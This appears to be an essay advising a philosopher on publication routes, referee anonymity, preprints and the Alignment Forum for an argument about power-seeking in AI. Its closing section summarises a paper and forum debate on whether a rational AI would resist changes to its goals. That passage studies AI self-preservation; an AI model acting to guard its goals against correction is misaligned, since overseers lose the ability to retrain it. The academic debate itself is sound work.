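Conceptual papers may not appear this quickly, because arXiv requires position papers in computer science to pass peer review first. The rule, announced on 31 October 2025, also covers review articles. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and workshop review is generally not enough. Neither type of paper was on arXiv's list of accepted content before the rule, but moderators admitted some at their discretion. arXiv attributed the change to the large number of submissions, many of them easy to produce with generative AI.

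If the philosopher proves that different ways of counting goals give different answers about power-seeking, the paper should count as research and could appear on arXiv within days. If arXiv classed it as a position paper instead, the author would have to wait at least 141 days for NeurIPS to accept it, and many months longer if NeurIPS rejected it. A conference would then save little time compared with a journal, unless the author posted the draft on PhilArchive or a forum in the meantime.

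### Routes for conceptual arguments

The main tracks do not exclude conceptual work. ICML asks authors to support their claims with either reproducible experiments or sound theoretical analysis, and NeurIPS welcomes interdisciplinary submissions that fit none of its usual categories. But ICML also requires a paper to be of significant interest to the machine learning community, and an argument about what "most goals" means might not meet that requirement even if every step were correct.

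Position paper tracks are a possible alternative, but the one at NeurIPS had a much lower acceptance rate in its first year. NeurIPS (2025) reported that the track received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and desk rejections, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40 of them, or about 8%. At that rate, an author would need twelve or thirteen attempts on average to get a paper accepted.

The chairs accepted few papers so that they could give each one more publicity. They also turned down some strong papers that needed specialised knowledge, because they wanted a broad discussion. The objection to counting goals depends on a technical point about probability, so this preference would have counted against it. After complaints that the track was too exclusive, the chairs recommended a higher acceptance rate in future.

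The chairs also missed their timetable in the first year. More reviewers than expected failed to finish their work or stopped answering, and the chairs had to recruit emergency replacements to get three reviews for every paper. Before the decisions came out, they advised authors to start preparing their papers for other conferences. Authors could not reply to reviewers directly and filled in a survey instead, partly because the chairs worried that authors bully reviewers into raising their scores. In 2026 the track returned to a discussion between authors and reviewers, on the same dates as the main track.

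Position papers require no experiments, which may make them unusually easy to produce with a chatbot. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track, who included the philosopher Seth Lazar, checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates how likely each is to contain AI-generated text. It flagged every passage in 28% of the papers, up from 8% the year before. The figure was 2% for submissions to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets.

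The chairs then used shorter passages of about 100 words, so that a few sentences would not cause a long passage to be flagged. They desk-rejected 178 papers, including every paper with at least 90% of its passages flagged and some with lower scores but other evidence, such as an author's false declaration. Another 123 papers would be rejected unless their authors could show through a version history that the ideas came before the AI's edits. The chairs argued that fluent AI text can differ from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to find the mistakes. They tested the detector on passages from ten older papers, and it flagged none that AI had only copy-edited. Ten papers is a small sample, so a philosopher who uses AI for editing would be wise to keep earlier drafts.

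Workshops are the quickest route that includes review. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, each with its own call for papers. It suggested a submission date of 29 August and required workshops to notify authors by 29 September. At ICML the interval was three weeks, from 24 April to 15 May, according to the ICML dates page. A workshop on alignment is also more likely than a large conference to find reviewers who know the argument. However, workshop acceptance carries less prestige and is generally not enough to get a position paper onto arXiv.

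The timing lets authors submit a paper to both a conference and a workshop. In 2026 a philosopher with a paper under review at NeurIPS could also submit it to a workshop in August, get comments from specialists in December, and revise it for ICML in January if NeurIPS had rejected it. A philosopher who waited for NeurIPS's decision in September would have missed most workshop deadlines.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal that takes submissions throughout the year, so authors don't have to wait for a deadline. The criteria for acceptance are whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A major advance is not required, which suits a careful argument with a modest conclusion. TMLR was designed to decide in about two months, which would be faster than any of the three conferences in 2026. Papers published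 there can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers for presentation, 64 of them from TMLR.

Two smaller venues may also suit conceptual papers. The ICLR blog post track had a deadline of 7 December 2025 and announced decisions 76 days later. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) publishes many papers similar in style to position papers. FAccT (2026) introduced a revise and resubmit, so authors can answer objections by changing the paper, as they would at a journal. Its submissions are also growing quickly, up 21% in a year to a record 985.

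### Too many papers for the reviewers

At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The 2027 timetable allows 43 days between the deadline and the release of reviews, including the time organisers need to assign papers. A referee for the BJPS takes 32 days on average to write one report. Conference reviewers therefore have much less time per paper, which may be a bigger problem for a philosophical argument that depends on a subtle distinction than for a table of results.

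Resubmission adds to reviewers' workload. At a 26% acceptance rate, a paper is submitted to almost four conferences on average before one accepts it. With about four reviews each time, it receives about fifteen in total, compared with six at philosophy journals that accept 20% of papers. ICML also says that noisy scores give authors a reason to submit more borderline papers and hope for lucky reviews. The extra submissions leave reviewers with less time for each paper.

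Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), an analysis found that 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews were written entirely by AI and more than half showed signs of AI use. A similar test of reviews from the 2022 conference labelled nearly all of them as fully human. AI detectors make mistakes, but a false positive rate near 21% would have shown up in the 2022 reviews too.

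ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and take responsibility for what it wrote. The organisers later ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, so that the chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality. ICLR also desk-rejected papers after people had confirmed that the papers cited publications that do not exist.

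ICLR 2026 also lost much of its discussion between authors and reviewers. A user exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and publish the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset all scores to their values before authors replied, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. The new chairs had to estimate what reviewers would have concluded if the discussion had continued, so an author who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer depended on the new chair noticing. Acceptances still followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

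ICML tried to accommodate both sides of the argument about AI by adopting two review policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes one policy that banned reviewers from using AI and another that let them use it for tasks such as understanding the paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that 506 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting broke the rules. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions, so authors can lose a paper because of how a co-author reviewed someone else's.

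For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author who has previously published at a major machine learning venue. ICLR explains that AI now lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" on subjects they do not understand, and that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. It desk-rejected a quarter of those submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though some were excellent.

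A philosopher with twenty articles in philosophy journals counts as a newcomer under this rule, because the list of qualifying venues covers only machine learning and neighbouring fields. ICLR admits that the limit will constrain established interdisciplinary researchers. A qualified co-author would remove the limit and might also know what reviewers expect. Without one, the philosopher's chances of acceptance are probably lower than 26%, though better than the average for a group that includes many careless papers. If the chance were 13% at each of the three conferences, a paper first submitted to ICLR would take about three and a half years on average to be accepted by one of them.

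## Author anonymity and whether to post a draft

The philosopher with the objection about counting goals will probably wait more than a year for publication, whichever route they take. Posting a draft lets people read the paper in the meantime, but it also makes it easier for referees to find out who wrote it. How much this matters depends on who the author is and whether referees judge a paper differently when they know the author.

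### What the rules allow

Machine learning conferences require anonymous submissions but let authors post drafts online under their own names. ICML does not count it as a breach of anonymity if reviewers can identify an author from material published elsewhere, but it asks them not to look for such material. NeurIPS gives the same instruction, and a reviewer who finds a preprint by accident can continue reviewing. The preprint must not say that the paper is under review at NeurIPS. ICLR allows a nearly identical version on arXiv if the submission does not refer to it explicitly. *A more open process*, which explains the rules of ICLR's blog post track, calls reviewing papers that are already on arXiv "overwhelmingly common" in machine learning.

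NeurIPS allows preprints partly because they carry a date, which matters when two people have the same idea. In 2026, papers were due on 6 May, and NeurIPS generally treated work that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers could not reject a submission for resembling it. If somebody else had made the philosopher's objection to counting goals in an April post, reviewers could not have rejected the paper for the resemblance, though it would have faced some extra checks for plagiarism. If the post had appeared in February, it would have counted as earlier work, and the philosopher would have had to convince the area chair, who settles difficult questions of dating, that their own draft came first.

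The BJPS recommends that authors with a preprint use a different title and a paraphrased abstract. This helps against a referee who searches for the title online, but not against one who has already read the draft. CHIIR, a computing conference on how people search for information, also relies on a changed title and abstract. In addition, it asks reviewers to report any public version they become aware of, and its chairs check preprint archives to see whether authors have disclosed theirs.

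Some philosophy journals go further and exclude referees who know the author. In its message to potential referees, quoted in *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), Ergo asks anyone who knows the author to decline without explanation, because an explanation could reveal the author's name to the editor. Ergo adds that the recipient might even be the author.

A preprint therefore reduces the author's anonymity at a conference, where reviewers who have seen it stay on, and delays review at a strict journal, where such reviewers drop out. The BJPS says that its editors sometimes send twenty or more invitations for one paper, and wait a week before replacing anyone who does not answer. If half the people willing to review a paper on alignment had already read the draft, the editors would need about twice as many invitations.

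A few journals object to drafts for reasons unrelated to anonymity. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Posting unpublished work online?*, Michael Magoulias suggested that American Philosophical Quarterly bans open-access drafts to protect its subscription income. He wrote that most traditional publishers do not treat a preprint as prior publication.

### How often referees learn the name

Even without a preprint, anonymity often fails. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies from several disciplines in which hiding the author's identity worked between 53% and 79% of the time. In computer science, Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that more than a third of reviewers search online for the papers they are reviewing. If each of three reviewers has a one in three chance of searching, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. A search reveals the author only if there is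 something to find, so posting a named draft makes it more likely that a reviewer will identify the author.

Philosophers have what one commenter on Leiter Reports called a sort of honour code against looking up authors, though the commenter thought it hard not to guess when an author has a distinctive style. Another commenter, who works on the philosophy of conspiracy theories, wrote that any competent referee would recognise their papers as theirs within a couple of paragraphs. If every referee who guessed the author had to withdraw, only those who did not know the field would be left. The philosophy of alignment is also small enough for this to be a problem, at least for authors who have written on it before.

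Editors who don't know the author's name can't see conflicts of interest. Commenters on Leiter Reports had been invited to referee their own paper or a student's. They declined, but David Velleman doubted that everyone would, and thought somebody at the journal should know who the author is. Steven French replied for the BJPS that no editor could keep track of everybody's friends, colleagues and former students across the whole philosophy of science. The journal trusts referees to declare conflicts and stops inviting those it catches hiding one, though another commenter asked whether being excused from refereeing would be a reward.

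### What a name does to a verdict

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that show reviewers the same work with different information about its author. Ballantyne and Celniker describe one by Huber and colleagues (2022), who invited researchers to review the same manuscript. Some invitations named a Nobel laureate as the corresponding author, some named an author of low professional status, and some gave no name. Researchers who saw the laureate's name were more likely to agree to review the manuscript and to recommend accepting it, and less likely to recommend rejecting it.

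Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had earlier found a similar result in computer science. Reviewers who could see authors' names favoured well-known authors and institutions significantly more than reviewers who could not.

Pleskac and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers are right to favour famous authors because good researchers tend to go on writing good papers. They studied talks and posters submitted to a meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. According to Ballantyne and Celniker, reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with senior co-authors and marked down Asian authors, while reviewers who did not see them showed neither bias. Knowing the names did not help reviewers predict which submissions experts would rate highly, which talks would draw an audience or which work would later be published. The study covered only one meeting in one field, but checking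 whether names improve reviewers' predictions is the right test.

Preprints are harder to study, because authors choose whether to post them. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) examined 5,050 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020, comparing papers that were on arXiv before review with those that were not. They measured how closely the authors' reputation correlated with scores and acceptance in each group. According to later researchers' summaries, papers with popular preprints were more likely to be accepted, and reviewers with little confidence in their own judgement were particularly inclined to favour well-known authors. But a preprint may be popular because the paper is good, so the higher acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers were biased.

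A philosopher writing for machine learning reviewers should probably worry most about those who are unsure of their assessments. Few machine learning reviewers know much decision theory, and those who cannot tell whether an argument works have more reason to rely on the author's reputation.

### The ACL's anonymity period

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on natural language processing, tried to keep reviewers from seeing named preprints but later gave up. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) traces this history and examines what happened afterwards. As arXiv became popular, some ACL conferences asked authors not to post their submissions, while others expressly allowed it. The ACL settled the matter in 2018 with an anonymity period. Authors could not post or publicise a named preprint from a month before the submission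 deadline until the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn.

The ban covered any text with essentially the same content, even if it was shorter or had another title, so the BJPS's advice would not have helped. Authors who had posted a draft before the period began could still submit the paper, but they had to tell the chairs and could not advertise or update the draft. The ACL wanted to stop people from posting a placeholder early to claim an idea and filling it in later. The ban on updates would have been a serious drawback for an argument about current AI. If a new model had contradicted the philosopher's remark that chatbots show little sign of seeking power, the philosopher could not have corrected the public draft for months.

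Critics said the policy hurt early-career researchers, who most need to publicise their work and could not post a paper even when somebody else put similar work online. The ACL repealed it in February 2024. Authors can now post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for most of the conferences, tries to give priority to reviews by people who do not know who the authors are. The conferences also planned awards for work that its authors had not publicised.

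Pranav and colleagues collected 46,923 papers published at ACL venues from 2019 to 2025 and checked which had been on arXiv before the submission deadline. The share rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. It had also grown under the ban, because authors could still post more than a month before the deadline, but it had never doubled in a year.

The increase was uneven across institutions. The researchers ranked institutions by how many papers they had published at these venues. In 2019, the top 50 institutions and those ranked below 250 each had preprints for just under 8% of their papers. By 2025, the share had risen to 52.2% for the top 50 and 35.8% for those ranked below 250.

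Pranav and colleagues tested whether this affected reviews by analysing 1,923 reviews written between late 2023 and mid-2025. Reviewers had stated whether they knew who the author was. The table gives the average overall score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rank of authors' institution | Author unknown to reviewer | Author known to reviewer | No preprint | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.21 | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
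| 51–250 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.08 | 3.32 |
| 251 and below | 3.12 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

Papers from the top 50 institutions scored 0.26 points higher when the reviewer knew the author. The gaps in the other two groups were much smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the experiments, in which the benefit goes to authors with a famous name or employer.

The results for preprints are less clear. Papers with a preprint scored higher on average, by 0.20 points in the top 50 and 0.24 points in the middle group. Only the first difference was statistically significant, perhaps because the middle group had fewer papers. A regression found that the top institutions gained more from preprints than the others, but the averages alone give a researcher at a middling university little reason to think that posting is useless.

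These are all correlations. Reviewers may know an author because the author does good work, or because they and the author work on the same subject, which could also make them like the paper more. The data also cover only accepted papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to share their reviews. Pranav and colleagues argue that including only accepted papers controls for quality, but accepted papers still differ a great deal. Without rejected papers, the data also cannot show whether knowing the author changes a paper's chance of acceptance, which is what most authors care about.

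They also write that knowing the author lowers the quality of reviews, but their own figures go against this. For papers from the top 50, reviewers who knew the author wrote longer reviews (430 words against 368), and a language model rated both sets of reviews almost equally helpful. For papers from the lowest group, reviewers who knew the author gave more practical suggestions and made fewer vague complaints. However, reviews did get slightly shorter when a paper from the top 50 had a preprint.

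The researchers also surveyed 75 people in the field and interviewed 14. Three quarters of those surveyed agreed that preprints help authors at well-resourced institutions more than other authors, but nearly half thought preprints made no difference to decisions on their own papers. The share who thought preprints did make a difference is reported as 20% in the main text and 36.8% in an appendix, so the survey is best used as a rough guide.

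In the interviews, a graduate student at a top institution pointed out that well-resourced groups could get around the ban by finishing a paper a month early. A student at a much less prominent institution said the ban had further isolated researchers like them, who need visibility to find collaborators. Others defended anonymity as the only protection underrepresented people have.

Pranav and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the anonymity period protected the researchers it was meant to protect. This is fair, but it applies to a single rule that was fairly easy to avoid. They mainly compare papers with and without preprints, rather than scores before and after the repeal, and the people best placed to benefit from a famous name were also best placed to post before the ban began. The experiments remain better evidence about what happens when reviewers do not know the author.

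### Whether review should be anonymous at all

Philosophers disagree about whether editors should ignore an author's name even if they could use it well. Remco Heesen argued in *When journal editors play favorites* (2018) that editors who know some authors treat the others unjustly, even if they care only about quality and have no prejudice. A reply to Heesen, *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, restates his model with numbers that make it easy to follow:

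- Each author has an average quality *m*, which varies between authors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- The quality *q* of each paper varies around its author's average, also with a variance of 1.
- The referees' combined score *r* varies around the paper's true quality, again with a variance of 1.
- The editor accepts a paper if the best estimate of its quality is above 2.

All variation is normally distributed. If the editor does not know the author, the best estimate of the paper's quality is 2*r*/3, so the score has to be above 3. About 4.2% of papers score that high. If the editor knows the author's average, the best estimate is (*m* + *r*)/2, and about 5.1% of papers pass. Papers by known authors are nearly a quarter more likely to be accepted, although they are no better on average.

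This is because an editor with little information has to assume that a paper is probably fairly ordinary, even if the referees like it. With more information, the editor judges more papers to be excellent and more to be terrible, but the terrible ones would have been rejected anyway. Heesen proposes triple-anonymous review, which puts all authors in the position of the unknown ones. He accepts that this throws away useful information, so the journal will publish slightly worse papers.

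According to the reply, the editor can be fair without wasting information by using more of the referees' time on unknown authors. Suppose that the score *r* is the average of two referees' scores. If the editor sends papers by known authors to only one referee, their acceptance rate falls to 4.2%, the same as for everybody else. If the editor instead keeps two referees for known authors and uses three for unknown ones, both groups have a rate of 5.1%. The rates match because, in this model, knowing an author's average is exactly as useful as having one more referee.

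This makes the two groups equal but treats individual authors unequally. With a single referee, the editor's estimate for a known author is (2*m* + *r*)/3, so the author's record counts twice as much as the referee's report. Take a paper with a quality of 3, well above the standard for acceptance. If the editor doesn't know the author, the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. If the editor does, the chance is 76% for an author with an average of 2 and under 2% for an author with an average of 0. An author with an ordinary record and one excellent idea would therefore do far better if the editor didn't know them. Under triple-anonymous review, the paper has a 50% chance whoever wrote it.

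The model also assumes that editors know how good each author is on average. Ballantyne and Celniker give several reasons to doubt that they ever do. Editors see an author's published papers but not their failures, so the author's record looks better than it is. Authors also change subjects and collaborators, and some work less hard once they have a permanent job. As *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* concedes, few real editors come close to meeting the model's assumptions, so the argument is not a strong case for named review in practice.

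Another point in the reply is harder to answer. Even at a journal with triple-anonymous review, editors will recognise some papers, usually those by well-connected authors. Philosophers say they give talks on a paper before submitting it to improve it, but future editors and referees also learn from the talks who wrote it. They can also learn this from preprints. Official anonymity may then hide a bias towards well-connected authors without removing it.

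Ballantyne and Celniker nevertheless want anonymity to be the default. They call information irrelevant if it is not good evidence about the question the reviewer has to answer, and they think reviewers should not see such information unless hiding it has a significant downside. The author's name may be relevant in special cases, for example when a journal invites a senior researcher to look back on a career. They suggest handling other difficulties in stages, with referees judging the paper without the name and the editor then checking for conflicts of interest before accepting it.

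Their default suits conceptual arguments particularly well. A reader of an experimental paper has to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described, and their reputation might be relevant to that. Readers can check the objection about counting goals without such trust, because every step is on the page. The author's name is more likely to affect whether the referee finds the objection interesting, which shouldn't depend on who wrote it.

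Ballantyne and Celniker ask how scholars can keep the benefits of both publicity and anonymous review, and admit that they have no solution for preprints. If a draft spreads widely on social media before its authors submit it, many of the referees will know who wrote it, and the journal can do nothing about it.

One answer is to publish papers first and review them afterwards, as Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argued in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021). Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2022 that review before publication is useful because it certifies research. If authors published first, a rejected philosopher would not have to hide a paper from the next journal's referees, and nobody would wait a year and a half to read it. But reviewers would nearly always know who the author was, which by Heesen's earlier argument would hurt unknown authors.

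Copeland and Marin, in *An Opportunity for Reforming Peer Review*, also favour an open system, with an archive that hosts papers alongside signed comments from other philosophers. They report that Heesen and Bright themselves saw a risk that well-known philosophers would dominate such a forum. Copeland and Marin answer that anonymity does not stop insiders from dominating either, since style and citations show who is an insider. They think critics who sign their names would at least have to justify what they say. They also want reviewers to teach authors how to improve, which would help philosophers trained far from the leading departments.

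Several readers were unconvinced. One described a friend from an unranked doctoral programme who, after years on the job market, published an original paper in the Philosophical Review and moved straight into a permanent-track job. The commenter doubted that anybody would have read the paper in a less prominent journal. Another reader, Marc Champagne, feared that authors who had to satisfy a crowd before publication would end up reporting the crowd's consensus.

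The commenter's story is only one case, but it shows what the open system would have to replace. Even people outside the field can give some weight to a journal acceptance decided without knowledge of the author's name. A hiring committee can learn little from a signed comment in an archive unless it knows the signer.

### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, unrelated to preprints, revealed the identities of ICLR authors, reviewers and area chairs. According to ICLR, the organisers learned of the flaw on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then, somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, nearly half the total, and the data was circulating online.

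Early the next morning, the organisers found that a user had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming the reviewers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR later established that the flaw had existed for three weeks, since the start of the discussion with authors. Nobody could be sure which reviewers had changed their scores under pressure, so the organisers reset all the scores. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would take too much work. OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who had spread the names.

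Other venues were less affected. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says that nearly all of its reviews were already final. As a precaution, ARR replaced the chairs responsible for nine papers, and it promised new reviewers for any resubmission whose earlier reviewers had been exposed. The ACL threatened people who used the data with multi-year bans from its conferences. ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff and better security audits.

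Authors lost less than reviewers did. ICLR would have published authors' names after the decisions anyway, and many authors had already posted their papers on arXiv under their names. Reviewers had expected to stay anonymous permanently, and most of the reported threats and bribes were aimed at them. People who fear exposure may be less willing to review, or to say plainly that a prominent researcher's paper is bad. An author who posts a draft chooses to give up their own anonymity and doesn't expose any reviewers.

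### Who gains from posting

Graduate students have the most to gain from posting a draft, but also the most to lose if they are recognised. A draft gives the student a public date for the idea and something to show hiring committees while the paper is under review. It may not bring much discussion. When a commenter on Leiter Reports asked whether any little-known philosopher had ever received constructive comments from a stranger on a posted paper, the only direct answer came from someone who had posted several dozen pieces and heard from a handful of strangers, all of whom had written books that the pieces criticised.

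Posting does not guarantee credit either. The junior philosopher whose question started the discussion had posted a paper that many people downloaded, and then saw some of them discuss its ideas without citing it. Another commenter reported having drafts plagiarised more than once. The date on a preprint helps to prove who had an idea first, but that only matters if other people care who was first.

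For a student who wants to publish in a leading philosophy journal, the case for waiting to post a draft is fairly strong. Triple-anonymous review is one of the few times their work will be judged by people who don't know who their supervisor is, and a public draft can reveal who wrote the paper. The student can still get comments by sending the paper privately to a few people, though those readers become harder to use as referees. Machine learning researchers are a good choice because a philosophy journal is less likely to ask them to review the paper. If the first journal rejects the paper after a long review, or a rival publishes something similar, the student can post it then.

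At a machine learning conference, the same student should probably post. Reviewers who see the preprint don't have to withdraw, about half of the papers at ACL venues now have one, and the ACL reviews show no significant penalty for authors from less prominent institutions. That evidence covers only accepted papers, so it cannot rule out that a few students are rejected because they posted. But other people working on alignment will read the paper months earlier, which is worth a small risk for this subject.

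A well-known author loses little by posting. Many referees would recognise the argument from talks or from its style, and the evidence suggests that those who do will be a little kinder to it. At a conference with limited places, this puts other authors at a disadvantage. The main drawback for the well-known author is that journals such as the BJPS and Ergo take longer to find referees. An author who does not care about anonymity could avoid this delay by choosing a venue that shows referees the authors' names, such as the new Alignment journal.

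Well-known authors should be more careful about the quality of what they post, because people will read it. One commenter on Leiter Reports often found errors in drafts after circulating them, and warned that someone who has read a draft may not bother with the published version. A mistake in the first version of the objection about counting goals could therefore remain in other people's replies long after the author has corrected it.

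Anonymous review hides the missing affiliation of an author outside academia, but it does not remove every disadvantage. At ICLR 2026, papers without an author on the programme committee did much worse than others, although reviewers were not supposed to know who had written them. Prejudice against unknown names can explain at most part of that gap. More of it probably comes from careless papers and from authors who do not know what reviewers in the field expect. Posting a public draft can help such authors learn what reviewers expect by attracting criticism before the deadline.

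Practical obstacles also push such authors towards posting on a forum. An outsider needs an endorsement for arXiv or PhilSci-Archive and an OpenReview profile for NeurIPS or ICLR. Profile approval can take two weeks for somebody without an institutional email address, so anyone who starts in the last week before the deadline may miss it. A rejection from ICLR also stays online under the author's name, and an author who withdraws the paper after seeing the reviews loses anonymity at once. This may hurt more when a search for the author's name brings up nothing else.

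An outsider who mainly wants to influence alignment research should usually post a draft first, since they need readers and have no hiring committee to impress. An outsider who wants philosophers to take the argument seriously may do better to keep the draft private and submit it to a triple-anonymous journal. The referees won't see an affiliation they could hold against the paper, and if it is good enough to be accepted, the acceptance will count for more than anything the author could say about themselves.

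## What posting on the Alignment Forum provides

The philosopher can post the objection about counting goals to a forum, where people can read and criticise it the same day. Whether anyone qualified does so depends on how the site directs readers' attention. Criticism is of limited use once a journal has accepted the paper.

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 after a trial that began in July. Its founders, quoted on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but they expected a website to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. By 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or between four and five comments per post.

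### Membership and promotion

The Forum shares its code and database with LessWrong, which also covers rationality, philosophy and many other subjects. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but the Forum shows only a selection of LessWrong's content.

In 2021 the Forum had between 50 and 100 members. The administrators usually admit a person only after several existing members are excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. They are this selective because members can also promote anyone's post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum.

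When the administrators decide on a submission from a non-member, they consider the reaction on LessWrong. If several members are already discussing a post there, the administrators will probably promote it, and the author can then answer comments on the Forum directly.

The Forum welcomes anything a researcher might bring up with a colleague or at a workshop. In a survey, 34 early users wanted to see new theoretical research and good informal discussion of the field's background assumptions about every week or two, and basic questions about advanced AI closer to every month or two. The philosopher would therefore do better to present the objection as a problem for an assumption researchers rely on than as a general essay about what goals are.

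Some researchers have found the Forum hard to join. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher reports applying three times and being able to get an answer only through a personal contact. They had co-written a post on the Forum but could not reply to the comments on it. An administrator apologised and said that the missing reply function was a bug. Applications were never meant to get individual replies, but the administrators consult them when they occasionally invite new members.

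The administrator also defended the closed membership. Before the launch, almost all the researchers the team spoke to had said they would not join an open forum, because they expected the discussion to be poor. The complainant accepted the need for high standards but disliked having to wait and hope that a member would notice a post. The complainant had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference.

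This exchange seems to predate the Forum's three-day queue for non-members, which was introduced in August 2021 and partly addresses the complaint. The administrator had argued against queues because authors get no response while they wait, but LessWrong readers can now respond during that time.

### Votes, corrections and the annual review

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also earn karma for what they write. LessWrong and the Forum keep separate scores, so a philosopher could be popular with LessWrong's general readers but have no standing among alignment researchers.

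Some votes count more than others. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one user reported that their ordinary upvote was worth two points and their strong upvote eight. Another objected that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The participants relied partly on a file of LessWrong's code, so LessWrong's voting system is probably similar.

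Weighted votes give more influence to people whose earlier contributions readers valued. Those people may be better judges of an argument, but they may also be more attached to the site's prevailing views. The philosopher is criticising an argument that many of them have accepted for years, and would need some of their votes for the criticism to be widely seen.

LessWrong's developers dealt with part of this problem by separating two kinds of vote on comments. According to the EA Forum, which copied the feature, readers can vote on whether more people should see a comment and on whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the commenter's karma, so a reader can reward a good objection without accepting it.

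The philosopher can quickly correct a post on LessWrong if a new model contradicts the remark about chatbots. But people who have already read the post have little reason to come back, and older comments may criticise sentences that are no longer there. Co-authors could not edit a joint post at the time of the membership complaint, so a correction might have had to wait for the person who had published the post.

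LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users reconsider older posts. The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, when the posts were 11 to 23 months old. The delay gives readers time to find out whether an argument has held up, but it makes the review too slow to correct a claim about a current model.

Reviewers can be blunt. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a researcher who had since developed a formal theory of power-seeking argued against including an older debate on the subject. The reviewer thought the debate was historically important but not very illuminating, and doubted it had changed many minds. A journal article rarely gets such a reassessment unless someone writes another article about it.

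### Real names and lasting pseudonyms

Authors and commenters on LessWrong can see each other's account names, which may be real names or pseudonyms. Some users may keep the same pseudonym for years. This hides who they are, but readers can still connect their posts to what they wrote before, so they can earn a reputation as they would under a real name. The EA Forum prohibits users from revealing the real name of anyone who is anonymous there or elsewhere online.

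With anonymous refereeing, an author can't find out whether a hostile referee is an expert or has misjudged similar papers before. The founders of the Alignment journal say that confidential review also lets reviewers do a poor job without consequences and prevents readers from examining the dispute themselves. On LessWrong, readers can look through a critic's earlier comments and see how other people answered them. Someone without a university post can also build a reputation there through good arguments alone.

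However, the founders point out that confidentiality encourages honesty and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from reprisals. A graduate student may not want to tell a prominent researcher in public that their paper rests on a mistake. A pseudonym would help, but a new one has no authority, and the student cannot list the comment on a CV without giving up anonymity.

Visible names probably also bias readers. Reviewers in the peer-review experiments favoured famous authors, and forum readers see the author's name, and usually the post's current score, before they start reading. The experiments did not cover forums, but there is little reason to think people judge more fairly there. Membership also depends on trust, which is why the complainant warned that the Forum could look like an old boys' club.

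For an unknown philosopher, I would expect these disadvantages to matter less than whether anybody qualified reads the post at all.

### The discussion of the timing problem

A 2025 LessWrong thread shows the kind of criticism a philosophical argument can attract. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticise the claim that a rational AI would try to keep whatever goals it has. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper for an issue on superintelligent robots and put it online on 3 July 2025. Southan then announced it on LessWrong and, on 31 July, on the EA Forum under the name Rhyss (2025).

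The usual argument is that an AI should resist attempts to change its goal because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. Southan and colleagues reply that instrumental rationality only requires agents to take the necessary means to goals they have. Suppose that Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night and refuses a slice on Tuesday. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to achieve it while she had it. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that giving it up is irrational.

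In the strongest objection in the thread *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing the button.

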